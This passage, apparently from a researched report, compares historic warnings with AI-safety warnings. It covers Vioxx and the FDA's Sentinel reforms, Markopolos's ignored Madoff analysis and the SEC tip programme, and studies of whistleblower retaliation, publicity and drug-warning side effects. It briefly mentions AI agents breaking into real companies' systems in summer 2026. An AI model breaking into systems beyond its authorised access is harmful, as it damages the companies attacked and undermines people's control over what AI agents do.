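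Congress also told the FDA to build a system, now called Sentinel, for monitoring drugs through the health records of at least 100 million people. The FDA can ask, for example, how many people had a heart attack within a year of starting each of two painkillers. Insurers and hospital groups search their own records and send back totals, so most patient data stay with them. Graham's study took nearly three years, partly because his team had to assemble and check the data for a single question. Sentinel can answer some questions much faster, but it has the same weakness as his study because doctors still choose who takes which drug.

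The reforms have lasted. Congress had to renew the fees, which it did in 2012, 2017 and 2022, but the FDA's new safety powers were permanent.

### How much was due to Graham

The APPROVe trial was the direct cause of the withdrawal. Gilmartin testified that Graham's study "played no role", and although Merck had reasons not to credit a critic, the dates support his account. Merck withdrew Vioxx six days after receiving the confidential trial data, and a month after Graham had presented his poster. The public warning in *JAMA* three years earlier had not led to a withdrawal.

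The withdrawal and Graham's testimony both contributed to the 2007 Act, but the withdrawal probably mattered more. The withdrawal and a separate controversy over antidepressants and suicidal behaviour in children had already led the FDA to commission the Institute of Medicine's study. Graham gave legislators an estimate of how many people Vioxx had harmed and an insider's account of why the FDA had been slow. But the Act did not create the independent safety body he wanted.

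The danger of Vioxx was unusually easy to check. Doctors can count heart attacks, and APPROVe had a control group that showed how many would have happened without the drug. The FDA also held Merck's detailed trial data, which outsiders used to test the published account of VIGOR. But the FDA lacked the power to order the trial that would settle the question, and the renewal deadline helped it get that power.

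Some AI warnings have concerned countable events, such as the break-ins of summer 2026. But no trial can test a warning of extinction, because there can be no control group. In early December 2026, companies could decline the government's reviews of advanced models, so no federal agency held a compulsory file on each model like the one the FDA holds on each drug. Congress also had no AI safety law that it needed to renew. The nearest equivalent was the annual defence bill, to which Grassley and Coons had tried to attach their protections for AI whistleblowers.

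## The warnings about Madoff and the tip office that followed

Unlike the FDA in the Vioxx case, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the power it needed to expose the financier Bernard Madoff, but the staff who investigated him didn't know what to check.

Harry Markopolos, who managed investments in Boston, told the SEC in May 2000 that Madoff's fund was probably a fraud, and he repeated the warning as late as April 2008. The fund collapsed that December because too many investors wanted their money back. The ignored warnings were one of several reasons Congress created a programme in July 2010 that pays people for information about securities fraud.

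### A fund that almost never lost money

In late 1999 Markopolos's employer asked him to copy the strategy of Bernard Madoff, a New York manager whose returns were remarkably steady. Markopolos (2009) told Congress in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* that he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading a one-page marketing document, and thought he had proved it within four hours.

Madoff said he bought shares in 30 to 35 large companies, chosen to track the S&P 100 share index. He said he also sold call options and bought put options, which are contracts whose value depends on the index. The calls would give their buyer any gains above a certain level, and the puts would pay Madoff if the index fell below a certain level. This is a real strategy that limits both gains and losses, but between those limits the fund should still rise and fall with the market.

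Madoff's reported returns had little relation to the market's. According to the submission preserved in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001), he reported a loss in only 3 of 87 months, while the market fell in 26. In August 1998, the market dropped 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. The correlation between his returns and the market's was 0.06, where 1 means they moved in step and 0 means they were unrelated. Markopolos would have expected about 0.5.

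Markopolos offered two explanations, both involving illegal conduct. Madoff might be running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Or he might be earning real profits by front-running, which meant using his stockbroking business to see customers' orders and buy ahead of them. Markopolos leaned towards a Ponzi scheme after a trip to Europe in 2002, where 14 banks and funds each boasted that Madoff would still take their money. This suggested a Ponzi scheme because such a scheme needs new money to survive, whereas new money would dilute the profits from front-running.

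### Counting the options

Markopolos did one of his tests in less than half an hour, using figures from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Madoff's marketing document, the calls he sold and the puts he bought each covered the full value of his shares. Anyone who knew how much money Madoff managed could therefore work out how many options he needed and compare that with the number that existed.

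One S&P 100 option contract covered $100 times the index. On 2 May 2000 the index closed at 776.75, so a contract covered $77,675 of shares. Investors held 102,745 call contracts and 122,731 put contracts that day. The table applies those figures to three estimates of the size of Madoff's fund.

| Money in the fund | Contracts needed of each kind | Share of all calls | Share of all puts |
|---|---|---|---|
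| $3 billion | 38,600 | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion | 90,100 | 88% | 73% |
| $12 billion | 154,500 | 150% | 126% |

In his May 2000 submission, Markopolos estimated that the fund held $3 billion to $7 billion or more. Enough options existed for a fund of that size, so his heading, "Not enough options exist", was slightly overstated. He argued that even at $3 billion Madoff would have held about a third of the market, and that other traders would have noticed and exploited him. By March 2001 Markopolos had heard that the fund held more than $12 billion. At that size Madoff would have needed 50% more calls than existed worldwide, assuming the market hadn't grown much in ten months.

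Madoff could have answered that he traded options privately with banks, outside the exchange. Varma, a finance professor, found the argument about the exchange valid and noted that Markopolos had also addressed this reply. Private trades that large would have exceeded the banks' limits on risk from a single customer, and Markopolos asked the SEC to confirm the trades with the banks directly.

### Eight years of submissions

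The table lists Markopolos's main approaches to the SEC, mostly from his testimony.

| Date | What he sent | What he heard back |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Eight pages, which he presented to the head of enforcement in Boston | Nothing from the New York office, which was responsible for Madoff |
| 2001 | The same material, later with additions | Nothing from New York |
| November 2005 | A 21-page report to a branch chief in New York | No questions, though he called repeatedly |
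| June 2007 | Documents suggesting that Madoff was running short of new money | No sign of action |
| April 2008 | An updated report to the SEC's new head of risk assessment | Nothing |

Markopolos's warnings were excellent by the standards of the AI warnings. He named the firm, gave calculations that a stranger could repeat and asked for an inspection. The SEC could carry out that inspection without a new law, anyone's agreement or belief in a forecast. The 2005 report was also hard to misunderstand. Knab, who reprinted it, gives its title as "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud".

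A sceptical official could still have found reasons to doubt Markopolos. He worked for a firm that wanted to compete with Madoff. He didn't sign his reports, because he feared for his safety, and he offered to go undercover in disguise. He admitted that he had "no hard evidence of fraud, just suspicions". He also wrote that if there was a reward for uncovering fraud, he "certainly" deserved one. At the time the SEC could pay only for tips about insider trading, and over two decades it had paid five people a total of about $160,000.

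But these were reasons to doubt Markopolos, and his argument didn't depend on trusting him. The option figures were in the newspaper.

### The check nobody made

The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, published his investigation of the failure in September 2009. Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled* reports that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992, from Markopolos and others, and had carried out two investigations and three examinations. Markopolos told Congress that "nothing was done", but he had already known of an investigation in April 2008, when he wrote in an e-mail that the New York branch chief had "actually investigated this", though she seemed to lack the mathematical background. The e-mail is reproduced in *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York* (Markopolos,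 2009).

Her investigation was largely about a different question, whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser. That was a familiar legal problem, and the usual answer was to register. Madoff registered in 2006, and the SEC closed the case.

Kotz's office hired consultants to review the examinations. In their report for the SEC, they concluded that examiners had made critical mistakes in nearly every part of the work, did not understand how trades are executed and settled, and never got trading data from an independent source. Skill at reading a prospectus or catching a witness in a contradiction doesn't help a securities lawyer much if the lawyer can't tell an impossible options position from a large one. Markopolos said that one SEC official in Boston, a former trader, understood the fraud from the start. Another official, who also worked outside New York, followed the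 argument after several hours at a whiteboard.

Catching Madoff did not require advanced mathematics. In May 2006, he told SEC lawyers under oath that his trades cleared through the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of who holds American shares, and gave them his account number. He later said he thought it was "game over" and was "astonished" when nobody followed up (Insurance Journal, 2009). One request to the company would have shown that he held only a tiny fraction of the shares he claimed. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) describes how Kotz's office later obtained the records.

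Kotz found that the SEC had the authority to examine all of the firm's books and records even before Madoff registered (Hamilton, 2009). The SEC also turned down whistleblowers' offers of further evidence, according to The Washington Times (2009).

Private investors had less power but sometimes did better. Markopolos repeated a second-hand story about a fund manager who asked Madoff for records of individual trades, compared them with the public record of options trading, found that none matched and withdrew a lot of money. That manager had money at stake and knew where to look. He also had no reason to warn the public, since a rush of withdrawals might have trapped his own investment.

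### The articles of 2001

Markopolos's submissions were private, and he wasn't an insider. The public warnings appeared in May 2001, first in the trade newsletter *MARHedge* and six days later in the financial weekly *Barron's*. Both questioned how Madoff's returns could be so steady. SEC staff knew of the articles, but the consultants found that examiners had not properly evaluated them.

The articles gave Markopolos less independent support than they seemed to. On 1 March 2001 he told the SEC that journalists at *MARHedge* were using his material, and Michael Ocrant, who wrote the newsletter's article, joined his small team. Someone counting sources might have counted the same analysis twice. Ocrant did add to it by interviewing Madoff, which no one else on the team did.

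Markopolos tried the press again at the end of 2005. A reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* was eager to investigate, but Markopolos says the editors never approved the story. Madoff had once chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange, and a newspaper that wrongly called him a thief could have faced a ruinous lawsuit. The SEC could have checked the accusation without publishing it.

Madoff's fraud ended on 11 December 2008, when federal agents arrested him. Investors hit by the financial crisis had been withdrawing money wherever they could, and his fund, which seemed safe, was an obvious source. He soon couldn't pay them. Customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of it invented profit. He pleaded guilty in March 2009.

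### What the SEC and Congress changed

Mary Schapiro, who took over the SEC in January 2009, answered the inspector general's report with a list of reforms. The Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reprinted the list. The agency began to hire people with trading experience and train examiners to detect fraud. It later put all tips into one database, so that a complaint made to the Boston office would no longer depend on someone in the New York office reading it. New rules required many advisers who control their clients' money to undergo surprise checks by an independent accountant. Examiners also began to confirm clients' holdings with outside parties more routinely.

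The Madoff scandal caused these reforms, and senior SEC officials linked them to it in *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure to Identify the Bernard L. Madoff Ponzi* (Khuzami and Walsh, 2009). Markopolos's warnings also contributed. If nobody had warned the SEC, the collapse would still have embarrassed it, but officials could have said that Madoff fooled everyone. Markopolos's submissions proved that Madoff had not fooled everyone and showed where the agency had gone wrong.

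Congress acted through the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010. Section 922 requires the SEC to reward people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Together, the whistleblowers in a case receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The awards come from a fund financed by penalties on people who break securities law, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

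The information can be the whistleblower's own analysis, so an outsider like Markopolos could qualify. The Act also created a whistleblower office at the SEC and lets employees who suffer retaliation sue to get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. In 2018 the Supreme Court limited this protection to people who have reported to the SEC, so someone who tells only a manager doesn't qualify for it. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) suggests that the ruling may help explain why tips reached a record that year.

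The wider financial crisis was the main reason for Dodd-Frank, and Congress would probably have passed some version of it without Madoff. But the crisis was mostly about mortgages, banks and bailouts, which gave Congress no particular reason to pay for tips. The Senate committee's report on the bill relied on Markopolos's testimony that tips uncover far more fraud than audits do, and Schapiro had also asked Congress for the power to pay for tips. The warnings therefore contributed to section 922, though its design came from an existing programme for tax whistleblowers, which Senator Chuck Grassley had written into law in 2006.

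### Did Congress fix the right problem?

Although the rewards in section 922 encourage people to send tips, Markopolos had sent his without being offered one. Two officials in Boston understood his tips, but the New York staff responsible for investigating Madoff did not. The training and the new database addressed that failure more directly than the rewards did.

Rewards can still help in cases like Madoff's. Several of his employees knew about the fraud and said nothing, and a few million dollars might have tempted one of them to hand over documents. Options traders in Chicago had also suspected Madoff, according to Markopolos. Rewards also attract lawyers who work for a share of the award, so they have a reason to turn away hopeless claims and present good ones in a form an SEC official can follow.

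The drawback is that the SEC now receives so many tips that it could miss another warning like the eight pages about Madoff's impossible options trades. It received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and two people sent about 12,000 of them. Tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds reached a record 53,753 that year, according to Orrick (2026).

Few claims succeed. In fiscal 2025 the SEC made awards to 48 people and refused them to 275. The amounts vary enormously from year to year:

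| Fiscal year | Total awards | People rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $600 million | 68 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 |

A single award of $279 million accounts for much of the 2023 total. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) describes the fall in payments that followed. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, but awards recovered later in the year. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026), who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still considers the SEC stingier than before.

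Awards may soon fall again, because they depend on what the SEC collects. The agency brought 22% fewer enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion that year (SEC, 2026), including $235 million that a separate case had already satisfied. For the previous year, it reported about $2.7 billion, excluding such amounts and one exceptional case. A whistleblower deciding today whether to risk a career can't know how active the SEC will be when the case ends.

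### Does it deter fraud?

The programme could do a lot of good without paying anyone if executives behave better for fear that a colleague will report them. This effect is hard to measure because Dodd-Frank applied to every listed company at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee partly got around this problem in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Some states already had laws that rewarded people for reporting fraud against the state. If such a state's pension fund owned shares in a company, false accounts could cheat the state, so employees who reported them might have earned a reward even before 2010. Dodd-Frank should therefore have changed less for those companies than for others. Berger and Lee compared the two groups before and after the Act and found that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell more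 at the companies newly exposed to rewards.

In a hypothetical example, if the fraud rate fell from 5% to 3% at newly exposed companies and from 5% to 4% at the others, the extra one-point drop would be the estimated effect of the rewards. The other one-point drop would reflect things that affected all the companies, such as the end of the crisis.

That estimate is only right if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. State pension funds tend to own large companies, which may have recovered from the crisis differently. Nobody can observe all fraud, so researchers rely on detected cases or on suspicious patterns in company accounts. If rewards expose more fraud, they can make it look more common even as it becomes rarer, which would hide some of the benefit. The study also concerns the accounts of listed companies, while Madoff ran a private business, so it can't show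 whether rewards would deter someone like him.

### No penalty, no reward

A whistleblower's reward under section 922 is a share of a penalty, so someone must first have broken a rule, and the SEC must prove it or obtain a settlement, then collect the money. In fiscal 2025, the SEC approved an award for a person who had identified key witnesses and saved its staff a great deal of time, but it paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

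Paying tipsters a share of the penalty could work in principle for a case like Madoff's because stealing from investors was already illegal. The SEC didn't need to decide how safe an investment fund ought to be. Many warnings about AI concern conduct that no law forbids, so there is no penalty from which to pay a tipster 30%. Frances Haugen partly got round this by accusing Facebook of misleading its investors, apparently without result at the SEC. Jacob Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule.

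Even where an AI law exists, the penalty may be too small for a reward to matter. A reward of 30% of the $1 million maximum penalty under California's SB 53 would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. Protection from retaliation doesn't depend on a penalty, so it can also cover reports of dangers that are legal, as Grassley's AI bill would.

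## What studies of many warnings find

Researchers who studied samples of cases and ran experiments found that well-known whistleblowers usually suffer retaliation, that news stories get people talking for a few days, and that Americans are less willing to act on a warning about extinction than on one about jobs or children. In medicine, official warnings are common enough to study in large numbers, and there is evidence that even a correct warning can do harm.

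None of this research measures how often public warnings change laws or products, because nobody has a list of the ones that failed.

### What happens to whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 people from two lists of notable whistleblowers. One list came from the Government Accountability Project, which works with whistleblowers, and the other from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries.

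Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because 17 definitely did and the sources are unclear about another three. Harassment was the most common form, and at least four people received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

Half of the 30 made their first report to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. Shane Jones also reported internally at Microsoft before going to outsiders. Reports that succeed internally rarely become famous, so this doesn't mean that internal reporting usually fails.

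Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only successful tips and favours famous cases. They use "successful" loosely, since the 30 include Harry Markopolos, and for eight years the SEC failed to act on his warnings about Madoff. The sample is also small. Even in a random sample of 30 whistleblowers, a retaliation rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

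In an older study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started from frauds instead of whistleblowers. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first brought the fraud to light.

Among frauds that a company's own management did not reveal, employees exposed the largest share, at 17%. News organisations and industry regulators exposed 13% each, and the SEC 7%. News organisations' share rose to 24% when the researchers gave more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

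In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly changed. Journalists who exposed a fraud fared better than similar colleagues. Of the 17 journalists, none had been demoted a year later, compared with 12% of the colleagues, and 18% had been promoted, compared with 10%.

The 82% is higher than Beri and Baker's figure, but it covers only about 17 people and counts changed duties as well as dismissals. The true rate for all whistleblowers could be higher or lower than either figure. Dyck and colleagues point out that people who expect the worst may never speak up, which would make the average harm to whistleblowers look too low. But retaliation makes a better news story, so famous cases may make it look more common than it is.

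Money seemed to encourage employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the federal government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% in the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and how hierarchical each industry was. They found no sign that the protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, though their data ended only two years later.

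This matters for Grassley's AI whistleblower bill, which would protect whistleblowers but not reward them. Even if the law protects them, employees may reasonably doubt that a lawsuit can restore their careers.

The method is weak at identifying who first exposed a fraud. The researchers credited the discovery of Enron's fraud to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. They also couldn't rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some reporters, so the share credited to employees may be too low. The data don't include frauds that nobody discovered.

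### Whether a whistleblower changes the outcome

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared federal enforcement cases that involved an employee whistleblower with cases that didn't. The table shows the differences, as reported in ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017).

| | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
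|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentences | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

Whistleblowers may not have caused the whole difference, because a huge fraud is likely to attract both a whistleblower and a large fine. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing cases of similar severity, using measures such as how far the share price fell when the fraud became public. But they couldn't see whether investigators had used what each whistleblower told them. A few enormous penalties also distort the averages. In an earlier version, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), the researchers estimated that a whistleblower added $77 million to a company's penalties, over three times the gap in the table.

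It is also unclear how whistleblowers affect the length of a case. In the earlier version, the whole process took about ten months longer with a whistleblower, while the published version found that regulators began proceedings sooner. Both could be true, since a whistleblower can prompt investigators to start quickly but also give them many documents to read.

In 135 of the 148 cases with a whistleblower, the person complained after an investigation had already begun, so the complaint did not alert the government. An insider who comes forward late can still explain documents and name the people who saw them, as Arturo Béjar did in his testimony for the states suing Meta.

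The study covers only cases in which the government took action, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a tip is to lead to action. It would have left out Markopolos's warnings for as long as the SEC failed to act on them.

### How far publicity reaches

The effect of a news story is hard to measure because editors choose subjects that people already care about. If a newspaper covers immigration and people then argue about it, the coverage may have caused the argument, or people might have argued anyway.

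King, Schneer and White (2017) dealt with this problem in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* by choosing publication dates at random. Over nearly five years they persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to help, and 33 of these took part in the main experiment. Each round worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as jobs, climate or immigration.
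2. Between two and five outlets agreed on a specific subject within it and each prepared a story. For a broad area such as technology policy, the subject might be how a trade agreement affected hiring at firms in Philadelphia.
3. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the subject.
4. They flipped a coin. Heads meant that the outlets published in the first week, usually on the Tuesday, and tails meant the second.
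5. They counted posts about the whole policy area on Twitter in both weeks.

The coin flip made the comparison fair because an unexpected event was as likely to fall in the week with the stories as in the week without them. Over many rounds, the effects of such events tend to cancel out.

In a typical policy area, the stories produced 13,166 additional posts over the week, or 62.7% of an ordinary day's posts. An ordinary day therefore had about 21,000 posts, and discussion rose by roughly a tenth over the six days the researchers tracked. This is a large effect for about three small outlets. It was similar for men and women, for Democrats and Republicans, and across regions.

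It was also brief. King and colleagues found that page views of the stories fell by 95.7% between the first day and the sixth.

The experiment is strong evidence that coverage causes discussion, but it doesn't show that discussion changes policy, because the researchers counted posts rather than legislative votes or corporate decisions. They argue that officials pay attention to what the public says. That is plausible, but officials can notice an argument on Twitter and still wait for it to end without acting. Many posts also oppose each other, so more discussion doesn't necessarily mean more pressure for any particular measure.

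A leak also differs from the stories in the experiment, which had to be able to wait a week. The Facebook Files were breaking news in one of America's largest newspapers, and each new instalment gave people another reason to talk. Their effect on discussion was probably much larger, but it could not be measured the same way because researchers could not randomize when Frances Haugen's documents appeared.

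### Which warnings people say they would act on

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe).

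Each screen showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The survey used this format because people often give everything a high mark when they rate messages one by one. Each person did this 15 times, so every message appeared about 3,500 times. If people chose a message as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 500 times, it would have a net score of 700 out of 3,500, or 0.2.

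Among the message themes, jobs scored highest, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. Messages about children did well whatever the wording, and even people without children ranked the theme second.

The researchers work on AI risk and take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to lose. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger outside their experience. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this explains attitudes to AI.

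The test has several limits. It measured what people said would persuade them rather than their behavior. In separate focus groups, people worried a lot about their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The test also used only three messages per theme. A badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and a better-written message about extinction might have done better. Because respondents had to choose between messages, a theme could come last even if most people found it fairly persuasive.

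The test took place in October 2025, before AI agents broke into real companies' systems. By September 2026, most people in one poll worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and most thought slowing AI development would be good. Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction had reached a huge audience that month. This suggests that such warnings can hold the public's attention.

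The ranking may well still be right. The September poll didn't ask people to choose between dangers, and someone worried about "serious harm" could be thinking of a lost job or a hacked bank account. WilmerHale also linked the November election to everyday worries about AI, such as jobs and electricity bills, not extinction. That fits the 2025 result, except that none of the six themes covered electricity or data centres.

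A message that does poorly with voters can still influence officials. The 2023 statement on extinction, for example, influenced Britain's prime minister without a mass movement behind it.

Trippenbach and colleagues hoped that anger about everyday harms would lead to general rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They warned that it might instead produce narrow measures such as age limits on chatbots. So far, their warning looks more accurate. Children's deaths led to laws on companion chatbots, while the White House Accord's promise of independent audits followed the break-ins, which had nothing to do with jobs or children.

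### How a correct warning can do harm

The best evidence on unintended effects comes from drug safety, because prescriptions leave records. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of the FDA's warnings, covering 16 drugs or groups of drugs. A third of the studies concerned antidepressants.

Some warnings quickly changed what doctors prescribed, but many had a delayed effect or none. When the FDA advised doctors to monitor patients on a drug more closely, doctors tended to prescribe it less, and monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescriptions for others too. The main weakness is that most studies relied on insurance and pharmacy records, which show whether a patient stopped taking a drug but often not whether the patient was better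 off.

The FDA pooled 24 trials of antidepressants with more than 4,400 children and teenagers, and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the agency ordered its most prominent kind of warning, a box at the top of the label, and in 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25.

The warning had good evidence from randomised trials behind it. But depression itself can lead to suicide, so frightening patients away from treatment also does harm. Suppose 100,000 teenagers would take a drug that causes suicidal thoughts in an extra 2% of them, and a warning puts off 30,000. The warning spares 600 teenagers those thoughts. If going without treatment causes suicidal thoughts in 3% of the 30,000, another 900 suffer and the warning does more harm than good. If the figure is 1%, only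 300 suffer and the warning helps. The trials can establish the 2%, but whether the warning helps also depends on how many patients go without treatment and what happens to them.

Researchers still disagree about what happened after the FDA's antidepressant warnings. Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage*, used records from 11 American health plans to compare what followed the warnings with a projection of earlier trends. By the second year, antidepressant use was 31% lower than expected among adolescents and 24% lower among young adults. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, were 22% higher than expected among adolescents and 34% higher among young adults. Suicides did not detectably change. Antidepressant use also fell by about 15%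 among adults over 30, whom the warnings didn't cover.

Catherine Barber and two colleagues at Harvard replied that these poisonings were a poor measure of suicide attempts, because many people who attempt suicide by overdose take other drugs, such as painkillers, and some poisonings are accidents. They pointed to other national data showing no such rise in self-harm. In Britain, regulators advised against most of these drugs for under-18s in 2003, and prescriptions fell by about half. Benedict Wheeler and colleagues found no accompanying rise in suicides or hospital admissions for self-harm, which also counts against the claim of harm.

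In 2024, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues restated the case against the American warnings. They reviewed 34 studies, kept the 11 with the strongest designs, and concluded that the warnings had reduced treatment and increased suicide attempts and deaths. Soumerai had also worked on the 2014 study, so the review isn't fully independent of it. Even a well-designed comparison over time can't rule out every other cause of a change in suicide rates.

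The fall in treatment is well established, and the warnings and the publicity around them at least contributed to it. There is no proof that they increased deaths. Even if they did not, some young people probably went without a treatment that would have helped them, which the FDA had not asked for.

Public warnings about technology can have similar side effects. A ban on companion chatbots may deprive children of useful tools. After Haugen's leak, Facebook put new limits on internal safety discussions, which may have kept staff from learning about other dangers.
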